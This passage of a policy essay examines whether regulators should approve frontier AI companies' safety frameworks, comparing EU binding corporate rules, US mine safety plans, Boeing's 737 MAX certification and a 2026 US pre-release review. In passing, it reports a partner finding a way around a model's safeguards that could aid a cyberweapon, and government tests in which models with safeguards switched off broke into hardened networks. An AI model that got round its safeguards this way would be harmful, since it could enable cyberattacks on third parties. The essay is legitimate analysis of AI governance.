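A compliance review could find breaches that nobody reports. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outside reviewer could check whether a company follows its framework. The reviewer might read internal reports, interview staff and inspect the company's monitoring systems. She could also turn the framework into a list of specific controls and check each one. To check OpenAI's 30-minute limit on dismissing its most serious alerts, for instance, she could sample the alerts and look up their times in the logs.

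Anthropic's internal review in 2024 shows the kinds of lapses that might turn up. Besides the late evaluations, Anthropic found that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and that tests in one area weren't designed to leave the sixfold safety margin its policy required. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk, which may be right, but an outsider probably wouldn't have discovered them from public documents. The next version of the policy no longer required the sixfold margin.

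Vague rules are a serious obstacle to enforcement. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before some decisions. A reviewer can't find a breach of this statement, because Anthropic complies whether or not it asks anyone. The paper recommends stating when the company must consult experts.

The people involved in a review can also cause problems. Employees sometimes tell reviewers things they haven't told senior management, but they may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation or stand to gain from a model's release. Reviewers want the company to hire them again, which gives them a reason to be lenient. They also need access to sensitive information, which they could leak or misuse. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank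 Capital One.

It isn't obvious who should review compliance. The large accounting firms know how to run a compliance review but have very little expertise in frontier AI, while evaluation organisations like METR understand frontier AI but have little experience with compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues, one of whom works at METR, suggest combining the two. METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic's Risk Report assessed whether Anthropic's reasoning about risk was sound, not whether the company had followed its procedures.

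A review also needs consequences. In the most modest version the paper describes, the company announces that a review took place and delays nothing, whatever the reviewer found. In the most thorough version, it publishes a summary and holds back certain actions until it complies in key areas. A company that can choose between them has an obvious reason to prefer the modest one. A regulator could make the thorough version a condition of approval, or a statute could require it directly, much as Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028.

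### When approval protects the company

Approval could also make enforcement harder, because once a regulator has accepted a company's rules, the company can tell a court that it did what the state asked.

American courts have faced this question with medical products. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient claimed that a balloon catheter that burst in his artery was defectively designed and labelled. The Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of the device blocked his claims. The law on medical devices barred states from adding their own safety requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed the device through a demanding process that averaged 1,200 hours per application. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court reached the opposite result for a drug. The law on prescription drugs had no clause barring states from adding requirements, and a woman who had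 lost part of her arm could win damages for an inadequate warning even though the FDA had approved the label.

Whether approval protects an AI company from lawsuits would depend largely on how the legislature wrote the law. *Riegel* also left room for claims that a company had broken the federal requirements. If an AI law followed that approach, a company with an approved framework could be held liable for ignoring the framework, but not for the framework being too weak. This would give companies a strong reason to follow their rules, but it would be hard on anyone injured because a regulator had approved a bad framework.

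Approval could help a company informally even if it gave the company no legal protection. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, if a regulator had approved OpenAI's framework, OpenAI could point out that the regulator had read the ambiguous wording and hadn't objected. A judge might well find that persuasive. This argument is harder to make under BCRs, because applicants must acknowledge in advance that approval doesn't cover individual transfers.

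Homewood and colleagues warn that if a compliance review shows that a company knew about a danger and did nothing, the review may help to prove negligence later. A company might therefore hire a law firm to carry out the review, because legal privilege can keep the findings confidential. A confidential review would be useful to the company's managers and board, but not to a regulator trying to detect breaches.

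### Why would an AI company apply?

Corporate groups apply for BCRs because approval lets them send data abroad without further permission. AI companies in most places can release their models without permission, so if approval were optional, they would need another reason to seek it.

Legal protection is the most obvious incentive, and Ball's proposal offers it by shielding certified developers from some lawsuits. This would probably attract companies, but it would also bring back the problem in *Riegel*. A legislature could offer lighter supervision instead. The EU already does something like this with its Code of Practice, since companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

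Approval might also improve a company's reputation. Homewood and colleagues think volunteering for compliance reviews could do this, especially among customers who put sensitive data through the company's models. A government could strengthen the effect of approval by buying AI only from approved companies.

Approval could also give companies evidence about one another. Anthropic's promise to match strong competitors depends on such evidence, and a regulator that approved every company's framework and checked compliance could provide some of it. This would work only if competitors applied too, and the first company to apply couldn't be sure they would.

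In exchange for these benefits, the company would lose much of its freedom to change its rules. Anthropic put five versions of the RSP into effect between February and July 2026. If even two of those changes had needed approval, it might have spent much of the year waiting for a regulator, while competitors that hadn't applied could change their frameworks at any time. The companies most willing to apply would probably be those with careful rules that rarely needed changing. To attract the others, a government would have to offer something about as valuable as permission to release a model, and approval would then no longer be optional in practice.

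## How long approval takes and what the delay costs

In February 2025 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, put the average wait for approval of binding corporate rules (BCRs) at 18 to 24 months. It attributed the wait to the scope of the rules and the need to give applicants as much legal certainty as possible across Europe. Ross and Samasiuk, two privacy lawyers at the software company Autodesk, wrote in *BCRs*, an article that seems to date from late 2018, that estimates start at 18 months and that the process can take much longer.

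The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has conceded that the time approval takes may deter some applicants. Nobody knows how many, because a company that gives up can sign the European Commission's standard clauses instead without telling anyone. The EDPB's opinions do show how many applications succeed.

| Period | EDPB opinions on BCRs | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 to November 2023 | 80 | About 14 or 15 |
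| 2024 | Fewer than 20 | Fewer than 20 |
| 2025 | 25 | 25 |

The first figure comes from the EDPB's contribution to a review of the GDPR (EDPB, 2023), and the last from its annual report (EDPB, 2026). For 2024, the EDPB (2025) reported only a combined total of 20 opinions of several kinds, most of them on BCRs.

These figures count sets of rules, and a group that wants both controller and processor rules needs two opinions. Nokia, Worldline, Illumina and CSG each had two in 2025, so the 25 opinions covered at most 21 groups. The EDPB's register of approved BCRs has 253 entries, including approvals from before the GDPR. That is few compared with the number of multinationals operating in Europe. But approvals have become more frequent, so the wait evidently does not deter every company.

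### Adding up the deadlines

The procedure sets time limits for some stages. Adding them up shows how long one pass would take if every authority used all its time and nobody asked for a second draft.

| Stage | Basic limit | With extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to the proposed lead authority | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Co-review | 1 month | 1 month, or longer if justified |
| Comments from all authorities | 1 month | 1 month |
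| EDPB opinion | 8 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Lead's reply, if the EDPB wants changes | None needed | 2 weeks |
| Total | About 19 weeks | About 29 weeks |

The French average is 78 to 104 weeks, and the official deadlines add up to 19 to 29 weeks for a single pass. The deadlines therefore explain roughly a fifth to two fifths of the time. The remaining 49 weeks (78 − 29) to 85 weeks (104 − 19) must come from the stages without a limit, from repeated rounds and from the company's own work.

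Repeated rounds of comments could account for much of the gap. Suppose a draft needs five rounds of comments from all the authorities, four more than the table allows for. If the authorities take a month over each round and the company replies within two weeks, the four extra rounds add about 25 weeks. If the company takes two months to reply, they add about 52 weeks, 35 of which are the company's reply time. A BCR session, where the authorities meet to settle their differences, adds at least three weeks for notice and objections.

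The applicant must also translate the final draft into the languages of the authorities in all the countries it will send data from, which for Nokia meant 26 countries. The CNIL says that a more mature draft shortens the review, and it offers a self-assessment tool so that groups can check their drafts before applying.

Staff shortages probably also explain much of the delay. In 2023 most of the authorities told the EDPB that they had too few people and too little technical capacity and money. Ross and Samasiuk also blamed delays on scarce staff and on regulators' other priorities, such as enforcing the GDPR. At 25 opinions a year, each authority gets a new consolidated draft about every two weeks, and most drafts presumably come back at least once.

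The published figures don't show more precisely how much of the delay each cause accounts for. The authorities could fairly easily provide that breakdown by recording how many days each draft spent with the company, with the lead authority and with everyone else.

#### Corning's six months

The American manufacturer Corning got its approval in six months, with the CNIL as its lead authority. Carson, in *How did Corning get BCRs in just six months?*, puts the time for most companies at about 18 months. Her article is undated, but it doesn't mention an EDPB opinion, so the approval probably predates the GDPR. If so, Corning didn't have to wait for that opinion, which can now take eight weeks or more.

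Corning had prepared for years. It already had company-wide privacy training and a system for classifying personal data, and it set up working groups across the business that could produce documents quickly. It gave itself at most two weeks to answer any question from the CNIL. The CNIL official in charge watched the timelines closely and "ran this like a project," according to one of Corning's consultants.

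Corning and its consultants are the only sources for this, and they had an interest in praising preparation they had done or sold. Still, their account is consistent with the calculation above, because prompt replies and a regulator who keeps the review moving would shorten the stages that have no deadline.

In its *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), the European Commission asked for work on "streamlining and shortening the approval process" to be completed. The EDPB adopted its revised procedure in March 2025, a month after the CNIL published its average, so that average describes the old procedure. It is too soon to say whether the changes have helped, because an 18-month application begun under the new procedure would have finished in September 2026 at the earliest.

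### Mine safety plans in the United States

Braithwaite expected critics to say that approving each company's rules would overwhelm the regulator, but he had some evidence against this from American mines. Mining companies wrote their own plans for supporting roofs, ventilating tunnels and controlling dust, and the Mine Safety and Health Administration approved them. Officials told him the work had been time-consuming at first, but that most plans by then took only a couple of person-days. About 90% of dust control plans were questionnaires that the agency supplied and the company filled in. An innovative plan could take up to 30 person-days.

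Companies could also petition to replace a safety standard with an alternative that protected miners at least as well. The agency had granted about 600 petitions since 1977, and each took roughly three person-days of work.

A plan that needs two days of an official's time can still wait six months for approval, and these figures cover only the official's time. But they do suggest that reviewing company rules isn't inherently slow, and we can use them to estimate roughly how many staff an AI regulator would need. Suppose a dozen AI companies each submitted five versions of their frameworks a year, 60 in all. If 48 were routine and took two days each, and 12 were novel and took 30 days each, the total would be 456 person-days (96 + 360), or about two full-time officials. If AI frameworks took ten times as much work as mine plans, the regulator would need about 20. That is affordable, although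 it might be hard to hire 20 people who understand frontier AI.

The mining agency had seen thousands of roofs, but an AI regulator would start in the time-consuming early period, and nearly every framework might count as innovative for several years.

Regulators can also approve rules too quickly. One mining official told Braithwaite that the last four major disasters in the country could be attributed to a weak plan. Braithwaite gives a similar example from aviation, where authorities approve an airline's procedures for each new route. He expected approval to be routine for a flight from New York to London and painstaking for one from Auckland to Antarctica. He thought a failure of that scrutiny was partly responsible when an Air New Zealand plane with 257 people aboard crashed in Antarctica. Nearly all frontier AI frameworks need the kind of painstaking review he expected for the Antarctic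 route.

Public participation is another source of delay. Braithwaite wanted citizens' groups to comment on company rules, but he cites figures showing how long the delay can be. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission took an average of six months to approve a construction permit for a nuclear power plant when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an outside party had full standing to intervene. Opponents probably chose the most contentious plants, so their involvement may not explain all of the extra 23 months. BCR applicants wait nearly as long without any public comment.

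### Eight months in cybersecurity

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to beat a small, weakly defended computer network that the UK AI Security Institute had built for testing. By December two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest one. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both compromised a hardened company network, without human help, in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. (The conditions favoured the models. Their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.)

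If approval took as long as the French average, an AI company that submitted its framework in April 2026 would get an answer between October 2027 and April 2028. The framework would have been written for models that could barely break into a poorly defended network, and by the time the reviewers finished, it might be several model generations out of date.

How much the delay matters depends on the kind of rule. OpenAI published its definition of Critical cyber capability in April 2025 and was still applying it when it assessed Astra in September 2026, 17 months later. A threshold that describes what a model can do may therefore still be useful after a fairly slow review. But OpenAI announced its rules on monitoring its agents during training in August 2026, weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, and a regulator who took 18 months to approve them would have left the company without them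 for far too long. This suggests requiring approval for thresholds and duties, and letting the company update its tests and technical safeguards more freely.

### When a product has to wait

Slow approval of BCRs rarely stops a company from doing business, because it can usually send its data under standard clauses in the meantime. This may be one reason authorities and applicants have put up with such long reviews. An AI company might have no such alternative if the law required an approved framework before it could release models.

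| Situation | Rules that apply during the review | Does a product wait? |
|---|---|---|
| First approval, with no other lawful route | None | Yes |
| First approval, with another lawful route | The alternative, such as standard clauses | No |
| New model under an approved framework | The approved framework | No |
| Stricter amendment | The new text at once, if the law allows it | No |
| Looser amendment | The old text | Only if the old text forbids or slows the release |

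The first round of approvals would cause the most trouble, because every company would apply at about the same time to a regulator that had never approved a framework. A legislature could avoid a halt by letting companies operate under their existing frameworks until the regulator had reviewed them. Once a framework was approved, ordinary releases under it wouldn't need the regulator's approval. This is the main advantage over model approval, which makes companies wait for a decision on every new model.

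Amendments would sometimes delay a product. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI could have added the disputed safeguards and released the model immediately, or asked the regulator to confirm its reading of the approved framework and waited. The wait would have cost OpenAI sales but would not have made the public less safe.

Waiting does more harm when it keeps a bad rule in force. A company might discover that a required test gives misleading results but have to keep using it for months. Long waits also encourage companies to write loose rules so that they seldom need amendments.

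### Delayed AI releases in Europe

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* has the best data on whether regulation keeps AI models off the market. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

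Few of these cases kept Europeans from the best model available. The UK never waited for the model then ranked highest on an index of capabilities. The EU did once, waiting 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European developers could use the model through Anthropic's API from the start.

The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. The researchers relied on public sources, often the company's own explanation, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator than admit its product wasn't ready.

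Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, contrasted this with the EU's AI Act, which GovAI found no strong evidence had caused any delay. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

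The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, so differences in the law can't easily explain why the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If so, companies were mostly waiting to learn what the law allowed. Companies didn't need a regulator to approve their safety frameworks, so none of them was waiting for that.

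The study therefore supports opposite predictions about how rule approval would affect delays. Approval would add a formal wait, but companies would know before a launch whether their rules were acceptable, and uncertainty about that seems to have caused much of the delay in Europe. The net effect would depend on whether the regulator could reach a decision sooner than companies could resolve their legal doubts without one.

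Delays have also become rarer. GovAI found no public release that a company delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026, though companies did limit some models to selected organisations. GovAI studied releases rather than adoption, although *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reported its findings as evidence that data protection rules "are stalling AI adoption". GovAI suggests that American national security policy, including the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw two models, may now be the greater obstacle.

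### Ways to limit the delay

A legislature could choose among several designs for approving company-written rules without a two-year wait. Most of these designs already exist in data protection or mine safety regulation.

| Design | Existing example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the regulator | The EDPB's eight weeks for an opinion | Rushed reviews, or disputes about when the clock starts |
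| Silence counts as consent | Other authorities' comments on BCRs | Weak rules can pass unread |
| Model clauses | Standard contractual clauses; questionnaires for mine dust | Companies copy text that may not suit them |
| Provisional approval | Close to the EU's treatment of AI frameworks, which companies can use while the AI Office reads them | Harm can happen before the review ends |
| Informal talks before filing | US mine plans | The public can't see the bargaining |

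Deadlines are the most obvious remedy, and they seem to work where BCRs have them. The opinion on Nokia's rules came well within the limit. But that deadline covered only one stage and began only when the file was complete, so it did not shorten the six years before that. A useful deadline would cover the whole review and pause only while the company had the draft. The regulator might respond by rejecting drafts it had no time to read, so it would also need enough staff to read them in time.

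The law has to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Treating silence as consent is reasonable for the BCR procedure, since the lead authority must still make a decision and other authorities have had the chance to read the draft. With a single AI regulator, silence could mean that nobody outside the company had read the framework. If an amendment would loosen a framework, keeping the old rules in force until the regulator answers would be safer. The company would then have a good reason to explain its amendment clearly, though a slow regulator could in effect veto changes without giving reasons.

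Model clauses would save the most work on the parts of a framework where companies don't need to differ, such as how employees report a breach or who signs off on a risk assessment. The regulator could approve the standard text almost automatically and spend its time on the rest of the framework. Model clauses would be much less useful for thresholds and safeguards, because even the best existing frameworks score poorly on both. A model clause written too early might spread a bad threshold to the whole industry.

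Provisional approval lets a company use new rules at once, though the regulator may later reject them. This works well for amendments that tighten the rules, and the data protection authorities already let groups make most improvements to their BCRs without a new approval. Provisional approval is riskier for amendments that loosen the rules. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but if the company has published the model's weights, others will have copied them. The law could exclude irreversible steps, such as publishing weights, from provisional approval.

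Most of these problems come from applying one rule to every kind of change. A workable law might let stricter amendments take effect immediately and have the regulator approve standard text within days. The regulator could get eight weeks to review anything that loosens a threshold or removes a duty, and the old text would stay in force until it decided. Eight weeks would still feel long to a company with a finished model, but it is less than the 71 days Europeans waited for the web version of Claude 3 Opus.

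## Whether the regulator would be captured or outmatched

Even a quick review does little good if the regulator can't or won't turn down a bad framework. A captured regulator may recognize a framework's flaws and approve it anyway, because its staff have come to share the company's views or hope to work there. A regulator that lacks expertise may miss the flaws. Political pressure can make a regulator approve a weak framework from a company the government favors, or reject a good one from a company it dislikes.

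A captured regulator and an outmatched one may look alike from outside, but they need different remedies. Hiring more engineers would help a regulator that doesn't understand the models, but not one whose head takes instructions from the president's staff. The quickest way to get engineers who understand frontier AI is to hire them from AI companies, but that makes capture more likely.

### Braithwaite on co-optation

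Braithwaite listed co-optation, his word for capture, among the weaknesses of his model. He thought fewer outsiders would watch rules written for a single company. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader or Friends of the Earth might fight a lax national limit on industrial waste, but would be less likely to fight one factory's permit.

People living or working nearby sometimes make up for this. Federal mine safety officials told Braithwaite that protests by local miners had forced the agency to reverse its approval of some roof plans. The miners cared strongly about the roofs they worked under, even though national regulation did not interest them.

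His main safeguard was a set of national minimum standards that no company could negotiate away. For example, he thought the limit on coal dust should come from a national debate that included insurers and epidemiologists as well as mine owners and miners, and that a mine that couldn't meet the limit should close.

Lack of attention is probably a smaller problem for the best-known AI companies. GovAI, METR and the Midas Project have all examined Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules closely, although a less famous developer might not get that scrutiny. The company's own staff are the nearest equivalent to the miners, but many of them own shares in it, so unlike the miners they could gain financially from weak safety rules.

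The minimum standards are harder to reproduce. A legislature could require incident reports or outside testing, but nobody yet knows where to set the capability thresholds, and the thresholds are where a company has the most to gain from a lenient regulator.

Braithwaite treated evasion as a separate problem. He expected some companies to slip in provisions whose implications the agency would miss, because company lawyers would go over their rules "with a fine tooth comb" and no government employee would spend as long on them. He conceded that there was "no satisfactory answer" to this criticism, except that businesses find ways around every system of control. He suspected that simple rules for one company would be no easier to evade than complex rules for everyone, but said only evidence could settle the question.

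He also pointed out that companies influence ordinary regulation. A former head of the American drug manufacturers' association said it had commented on 60 proposed regulations over three or four years. At least a third never appeared in final form, and every one included a significant part of the association's suggestions. An official of the British association told Braithwaite that many government regulations were written in its offices. So having the government write AI rules itself, as Senator Cantwell proposes, wouldn't necessarily keep companies out of the drafting.

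### How the BCR procedure limits capture

A corporate group proposes the lead authority for its BCRs, but the other authorities can reassign the case and object to the draft. The lead authority also has little control over the EDPB's opinion, because it joins the drafting team only to clarify points and supply information.

Cases from elsewhere in data protection are good evidence that other authorities will overrule a lenient one. In December 2020 the Irish authority proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for telling people too little about how it used their data. Other authorities objected, the EDPB issued a binding decision, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. In July 2022 the Irish authority proposed to suspend Facebook's transfers of data to the United States without a fine. After another binding decision, it fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023.

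Neither case involved BCRs, and the Irish authority may have been cautious rather than captured. But both show that a second reviewer with the power to insist can make a large difference.

The procedure is much weaker on public participation. No step lets the public comment on a group's draft. The privacy group noyb could comment on the EDPB's general recommendations, but nobody invited it to comment on Nokia's application. Braithwaite feared much the same pattern, in which activists are involved in the general standard but absent when a regulator applies it to one company.

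After approval, the lead authority must "make the BCR available", but the procedure doesn't specify to whom or whether in full. Groups can leave details such as the audit programme out of the version they publish, so the public can read much of the rules but not necessarily all of them. Braithwaite wanted a public register of company rules, partly so that smaller companies could copy them.

Review by several authorities protects well against one of them going easy on a company, but less well against a mistake they all share. They all read the same documents from the same applicant, and no outside critic has a formal chance to show them what they missed.

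### Few companies and few experts

An AI regulator would find it harder to stay independent than a data protection authority does. Data protection authorities deal with thousands of companies and don't need the goodwill of any one of them. An AI regulator might deal with a dozen, see the same people every month and depend on them for most of what it knows.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems policymakers think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. These are the experts' opinions, not measurements of companies' influence. Control of information would matter a great deal in rule approval because the company would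 usually choose which test results to show the reviewer.

Experts also move between companies and government. An official who expects to apply for a job at a company like Anthropic in two years has a reason to avoid a bitter fight with it. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left for Anthropic in 2025. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK's institute. These moves don't show that anyone did their public job badly, and the institutes would have known much less without such people.

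(Promotion inside an agency can have a similar effect. In Braithwaite's experience, officials hostile to business stayed in junior posts, while those with a "cooperative relationship" with industry rose to the top.)

In 2025 the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff, and the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Both may have grown since. A rough calculation based on American mine plans suggests that about 20 people could review the leading companies' frameworks. Both bodies have more staff than that, but many of the AI Office's staff do other work, such as promoting AI research, and the UK institute has no power to approve anything. However, the institute's December 2026 tests of OpenAI's models show that a public body can build the expertise to examine frontier AI.

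The American position is harder to assess. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the June executive order on AI left unclear what resources agencies would get and which organisation should do the technical work. Earlier agreements gave NIST, the government's standards institute, access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but didn't cover every frontier company or require a public account of the tests.

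A body that relies on voluntary access has to stay on good terms with the companies, because an offended company could stop cooperating. If the law required approval, the companies would depend on the regulator instead. In that respect, a regulator with the power to refuse approval might be harder to capture than a testing institute without it.

### Would approval favour established companies?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of doing this by frightening people about AI.

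Approval could favour the largest developers even if nobody intended it. A big company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over billions in revenue. It would probably also apply first, and with BCRs, what regulators accept from early applicants seems to shape what they expect of later ones. If reviewers based their idea of a good framework on those from OpenAI and Anthropic, a newcomer with a different approach to safety might have to imitate them to get approved.

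A revenue or spending threshold would remove most of this problem for start-ups. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would require licensed verification only from the very largest developers. A threshold wouldn't help a company about to cross it, but a company that size can presumably afford a compliance department.

Delay also affects competition, because if only the established companies have approved frameworks when the law takes effect, they can release models while a new rival waits. Provisional approval would let the rival release its models sooner.

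### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. (The good American safety record that *Certified Safe* cites excludes these deaths, because both airlines were foreign.)

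The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but it had long delegated much of the detailed checking to Boeing. Some Boeing employees carried out reviews on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure. A House committee that investigated the plane's crashes also found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

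During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. An early safety assessment assumed it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA officials who needed to know about this change did not. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training, which had then left MCAS out of its report.

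Capture is only a partial explanation. Managers overruling their experts is typical of a captured agency, but an independent and well-staffed regulator can also make a bad decision if the company hides a change from it. The remedy for concealment is to penalize lying and give the regulator access to the underlying records. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf.

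The FAA certifies products, so the closest parallel in AI is approval of models. But approving a company's rules would leave even more of the checking to the company. A regulator could approve a framework believing that a model can only do certain things, and the company could then add tools or training that make the model much more capable. The framework would need to specify which changes require new tests. It should also require the company to report those changes, because a reviewer who sees only the original assessment is in the same position as the FAA officials who thought MCAS was weak.

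### America's pre-release review in 2026

The best recent example of political discretion over frontier AI comes from the United States, where the government began reviewing models before release in 2026. In his order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government would help select. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order said it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

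Companies seem to have influenced the design. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the review period had reportedly been 90 days until industry lobbied against it. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that companies had argued the longer period would slow product releases. This may be capture, or the companies may have had a good argument. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what the reviewers could have found in the extra 60 days.

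#### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on its export control powers, which let it impose a licence requirement by letter without consulting the public. Nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

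The two sides disagreed about the danger. Sacks, who had by then left the White House, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the concerns with the White House himself. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

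The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar capabilities. It was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. For these reasons, some people suspect retaliation, although Just Security says only that it isn't clear why the government singled out Anthropic.

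On 26 June the department let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos because it was now satisfied with the safeguards for them (Tech Policy Press). It lifted the remaining restrictions four days later, and Fable was back in general use on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

The episode drew similar criticism from opposite political sides. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, said the June letter amounted to the mandatory clearance that the order had disclaimed, and involved even less process than the voluntary scheme. The left-leaning Center for American Progress called the result licensing that was "voluntary" in name only.

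Lack of expertise may have played a part as well, since the dispute was partly about how serious a technical flaw was. But the main problem was that no published standard determined when a flaw justified withdrawing a model, and more engineers at the Commerce Department wouldn't have fixed that. Under rule approval, Anthropic's framework could have specified how to grade such a flaw and what to do about each grade. The government would then have had a standard for judging Anthropic's response, and it could still have kept an emergency power for threats the framework didn't cover.

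#### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by 1 August but didn't publish it. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that two months later it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had seen it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for the group, Allen (2026) argues that the public can't trust the administration to act in good faith, because it has a history of rewarding and punishing companies.

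In September the government released 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October it refused to release any part of another 30 records, totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*). It refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

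The government has reasonable grounds for some secrecy. If it published its cyber tests, a hostile state could learn what American agencies worry about, and a developer could train a model to pass the tests. But these risks don't seem to justify hiding the scheme's legal basis or the procedure for choosing trusted partners. Unless these are public, outsiders can't check whether the government treats similar companies alike.

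### Comparing the remedies

BCRs have several of the protections that the American scheme lacked. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to act independently and take no instructions from anyone. The standard for approval is public, and a corporate group can challenge a refusal in court. The June order, by contrast, creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

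| Remedy | Helps most against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent reviewers | Capture of one regulator | More delay, and they may all miss the same thing |
| Published reasons | Capture and political favouritism | Some evidence has to stay secret |
| Public comment | Loopholes that officials miss | Companies may send most of the comments |
| Outside experts | Lack of expertise | Many have worked for the companies or want to |
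| Appeal to a court | Political pressure | Companies will mostly appeal against strict decisions |

Having several reviewers works well in Europe because each authority answers to a different country. Two agencies under the same president would offer less protection against capture, although American bank regulators did disagree about living wills in 2014. AI regulators in different countries could review each other's draft approvals, and an authority from a country with no leading AI company would have less reason to protect one. Companies would then have to let foreign officials read sensitive parts of their frameworks, which the American government might well forbid.

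The easiest remedy is probably for the regulator to publish the approved text, the changes it asked for and its reasons for accepting any weaker rule, with redactions for security. This would also provide evidence of how rules change between first and final drafts, which is missing for BCRs.

However, publishing everything could backfire. When the FDA required drug laboratories to set up internal quality units, the companies argued that the units would write their reports as public relations if officials and consumer groups could read them. The FDA agreed not to ask for the findings in routine inspections. As a compromise, Braithwaite proposed keeping such reports confidential only while management followed the unit's advice. Under the same approach, an AI company's frank internal memo about a model's dangers would stay confidential unless the company's leadership overruled it.

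Public comment needn't take as long as the nuclear hearings of the 1970s, where opponents could take part as full parties. A regulator could publish a proposed framework and accept written comments for 30 days, perhaps only for first approvals and for changes that loosen the rules. During such a comment period, the Midas Project might have spotted the ambiguity about long-range autonomy in OpenAI's framework before it mattered for GPT-5.3-Codex.

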